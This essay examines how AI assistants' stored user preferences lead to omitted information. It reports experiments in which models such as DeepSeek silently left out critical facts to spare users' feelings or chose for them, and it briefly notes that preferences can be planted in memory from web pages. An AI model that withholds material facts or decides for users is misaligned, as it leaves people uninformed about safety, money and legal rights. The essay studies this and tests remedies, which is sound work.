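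Some models also withheld information to spare the user's feelings. One version of the memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers but recorded no wish for short answers. In 78% of its recorded reasoning with that memory, DeepSeek decided to leave something out because of the user. One such user was about to complete the purchase of a house near a river, and the answer omitted that flood insurance usually takes effect only after 30 days. This is paternalism, and it can't be defended on the grounds that the user asked for it. Preferences can also get into memory from a web page the assistant has read, so each note should record its source.

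RememberedAs suggests that a taste can remove information from answers, but it doesn't show that people come to harm as a result. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user, read each answer and make a plan. A grader judged 20% of the plans harmful or uninformed when the memory held only facts, and 22% when it also held the taste for short answers, a difference that could easily be chance. But the simulated user could fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, which many people with a generator and an attached garage couldn't do. No expert checked which items were critical, and all five models were inexpensive.

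### An instruction or a list

Cahyono tried two remedies under harder conditions. The memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. The first remedy was an instruction to keep anything that might change the user's choice or bear on their safety, finances or legal rights, and to add a one-line notice if the model had cut any details.

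In the second, the model first received only the facts and the question, and listed one to three points the user had to know. It then received the user's profile and wrote a simple answer that had to include those points, with a short note that more details were available.

The table shows the share of answers that missed a critical item, with the share that did so silently in brackets.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | List first |
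|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (54%) | 58% (5%) | 44% (3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% (39%) | 31% (8%) | 19% (0%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% (19%) | 26% (3%) | 16% (1%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% (22%) | 26% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% (18%) | 13% (2%) | 10% (1%) |

The instruction mostly led models to disclose that something was missing. GPT-6 Luna left out critical items just as often as before but disclosed the omissions much more often. Listing the points first restored more of the information than the instruction did in every model, although the difference for Claude Haiku 5.5 was too small to be reliable. It also made models less likely to choose for the user. DeepSeek chose for the user in 15% of the value-dependent cases instead of 60%.

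Neither remedy brought any model back to the rate it had with only facts in memory, and the list requires a second call to the model. The low rates of silent omission are also less impressive than they look, because the second step tells the model to mention further details in every answer, whether or not it has left out anything important. A user who reads "there's more if you want it" under every reply will probably stop noticing it.

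Still, the list is the better pattern for an assistant, because it determines what the user needs before her taste can influence the decision. Her taste then affects only the wording and optional details. This approach needs only one model, like the separate decision step that Jang and colleagues tested.

The list works because most people have an interest in not being poisoned and not losing money, so the model can draw it up without knowing much about the user. But it couldn't have known from the letter alone that Ruth wants to write in Italian herself. That goal counts because she chose it, so she can also say in advance how firmly the assistant should hold her to it.

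### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him more tightly if he begs them to let him go. People now use the name "Ulysses contract" for an instruction to ignore one's own later wishes.

Psychiatry has the most serious examples. Someone with bipolar disorder may ask doctors to treat her in a future manic episode even if she refuses at the time. Gergel and colleagues surveyed 565 people with the condition in the UK for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), and 82% endorsed such advance requests. Most supporters said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

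Ruth can't give that reason, because although she is tired and in a hurry on a weekday evening, she can still decide who should translate her letter. If she has asked her assistant to make her practise, its only justification for resisting her is that she asked for this, knowing roughly what such evenings would be like. That justifies some inconvenience, but not treating her as though she had lost the capacity to decide.

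People do benefit from milder commitments. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank that offered customers an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. Only 28% accepted, but after a year average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone who got the offer than in a control group. In John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), also from the Philippines, customers promised to save in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted. People can misjudge what they will do later even when they are trying to allow for their weaknesses.

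An assistant that agrees to hold Ruth to practice should therefore settle at the start which letters the arrangement covers, when it ends, how she can cancel it and what counts as an emergency. If she breaks it every week, the assistant should suggest an easier version instead of just resisting harder.

### A contented patient's earlier wishes

One of the hardest versions of this problem comes from medicine. In 1991, a medical student named Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed mystery novels, although her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day, and she painted much the same picture over and over. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she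 now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin thinks that treating Margo would violate her autonomy. In his view, we respect people's decisions even when they are poor judges of their own good, mainly because this lets them live by their own values. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier decision stands because she hasn't cancelled it while capable of autonomy, and her critical interests outlast her ability to think about them. Dworkin admits that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but he doesn't think this changes what her autonomy requires.

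The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). People who sign such documents often know little about life with dementia, and nobody has to inform them as a doctor must inform a patient before an operation. Many people take life a day at a time and don't much care whether it forms a coherent story, so critical interests may matter less to them than Dworkin supposes. Drawing on Parfit's work on personal identity, Dresser also suggests that Margo may have so little psychological connection with the woman who signed the document that it shouldn't bind her. But anyone who visits Margo can see that she enjoys her life now.

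Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) takes a position between the two. Many patients in the earlier stages of the disease can still value things, meaning they think it would be a mistake not to care about them, even if they can't plan a life around them. Jaworska thinks others should help such patients act on those values. On this account, Margo's treatment should depend on whether she still has such values or now only has things she enjoys.

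Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether a past decision keeps its authority over someone who can no longer reconsider it. Ruth can still reconsider hers, and both would let her cancel. Dworkin puts Margo's past decision above her present wishes only because she has lost that ability, so his argument doesn't let Ruth's January resolution overrule her in March. Dresser's point about ignorance applies to Ruth too, since in January she may not have known what the fortieth evening of drafting would be like.

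They might disagree about whether an assistant should follow an old instruction. Suppose a woman who has used her assistant for decades once told it to speak to her only in Italian, to keep the language alive, and she now has dementia and happily asks for English. Dworkin could say the old instruction reflects a critical interest. But the assistant should answer in English, because little is at stake in one conversation and continuing in Italian could leave her frightened and alone. An assistant shouldn't use a stored note to settle decisions like the one about Margo's antibiotics, which should be left to people and the law.

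### Two replies to one letter

At nine in the evening, Ruth pastes in eight sentences accepting the flat in Turin and asks for a finished translation to post in the morning. The assistant has notes on her resolution and her taste for short answers.

The assistant should first work out what Ruth needs to know, setting aside the note about length. Her letter accepts the landlord's offer outright, and under Italian law an acceptance can create a binding contract once the landlord learns of it. She may want to look at the terms again before she posts it, so the assistant should tell her this in a sentence, even though she likes short answers.

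If she has never asked the assistant to push her, it should translate all eight sentences. A useful reply would end with, "This accepts the flat outright, so check the terms before you post it. Want to draft the next letter yourself, and I'll correct it?" With the second sentence, the assistant acknowledges her interest without asking her to work on it tonight. If she ignored the same offer last week, the assistant should leave it out. Anthropic's exception for people who want to improve supports the offer, and both companies' rules support the translation.

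Now suppose that in January Ruth had written, "Until my exam on 12 June, make me draft every letter first, even when I complain." That instruction is a decision she made, as well as evidence of what she wants, so OpenAI's warning against treating a predicted decision as one the user has made doesn't apply. Tonight's request is her decision too, so the assistant can't choose between the two instructions by ranking who gave them.

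The assistant has to ask whether she foresaw an evening like this. She clearly foresaw being tired. She probably didn't foresee that a home might depend on the letter. Let *b* be the value of the practice she would get, *p* the chance that insisting on a draft makes her miss the post, and *L* the loss if she does. Refusing to translate is worthwhile only if

$$b>pL$$

If the practice is worth 3 to her and keeping the flat is worth 300, a 1% chance of missing the post cancels the benefit. The assistant can avoid most of that risk by pressing her to try while guaranteeing the letter: "You asked me to make you draft these until your exam, so could you send me a rough first paragraph? I'll correct it and translate the rest. If you can't face it tonight, I'll give you the whole letter now." Either way, the assistant includes the warning about the terms with the translation.

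If Ruth replies that she can't face it, the assistant should send everything. Under a strict reading of "even when I complain", it would refuse, as Ulysses' crew did. That might be reasonable for a birthday card to her cousins, because she could send the card a day late and she predicted that she would complain. Even then, she could get around the refusal by pasting the card into another translator. At the weekend, the assistant could ask whether she wants to keep the arrangement and whether to exempt letters about the flat.
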